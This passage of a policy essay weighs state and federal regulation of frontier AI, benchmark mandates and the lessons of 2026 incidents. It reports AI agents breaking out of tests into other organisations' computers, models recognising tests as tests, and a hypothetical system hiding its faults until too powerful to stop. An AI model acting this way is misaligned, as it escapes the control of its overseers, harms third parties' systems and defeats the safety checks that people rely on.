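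The state of AI testing supports this position. If California had required models to pass particular benchmarks in 2025, companies might now be spending money to pass tests that the people who designed them had abandoned. Requiring a test that a model could recognise as a test would be worse, because passing it would officially guarantee the safety of a system that might not be safe.

But state laws may not last long enough to provide much experience. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, and KPMG says it is unclear whether the laws in California, New York and Illinois will face a federal challenge. Trahan's new version of the Frontier Act would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one.

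The accidents of 2026 also weaken the argument for waiting, at least for some rules. Agents have broken out of tests and into other organisations' computers, so this is a demonstrated risk by the Reason Foundation's own standard. A requirement to isolate such tests properly and report every escape would not depend on a theory of superintelligence or a reliable test of a model's intentions. The accidents are much weaker support for a rule meant to prevent extinction, such as a limit on models' capabilities. Those who want to wait for evidence on that question are relying on smaller failures to reveal the danger first, as they usually have in aviation, but they would get no such warning from a system that could hide its faults until it was too powerful to stop.
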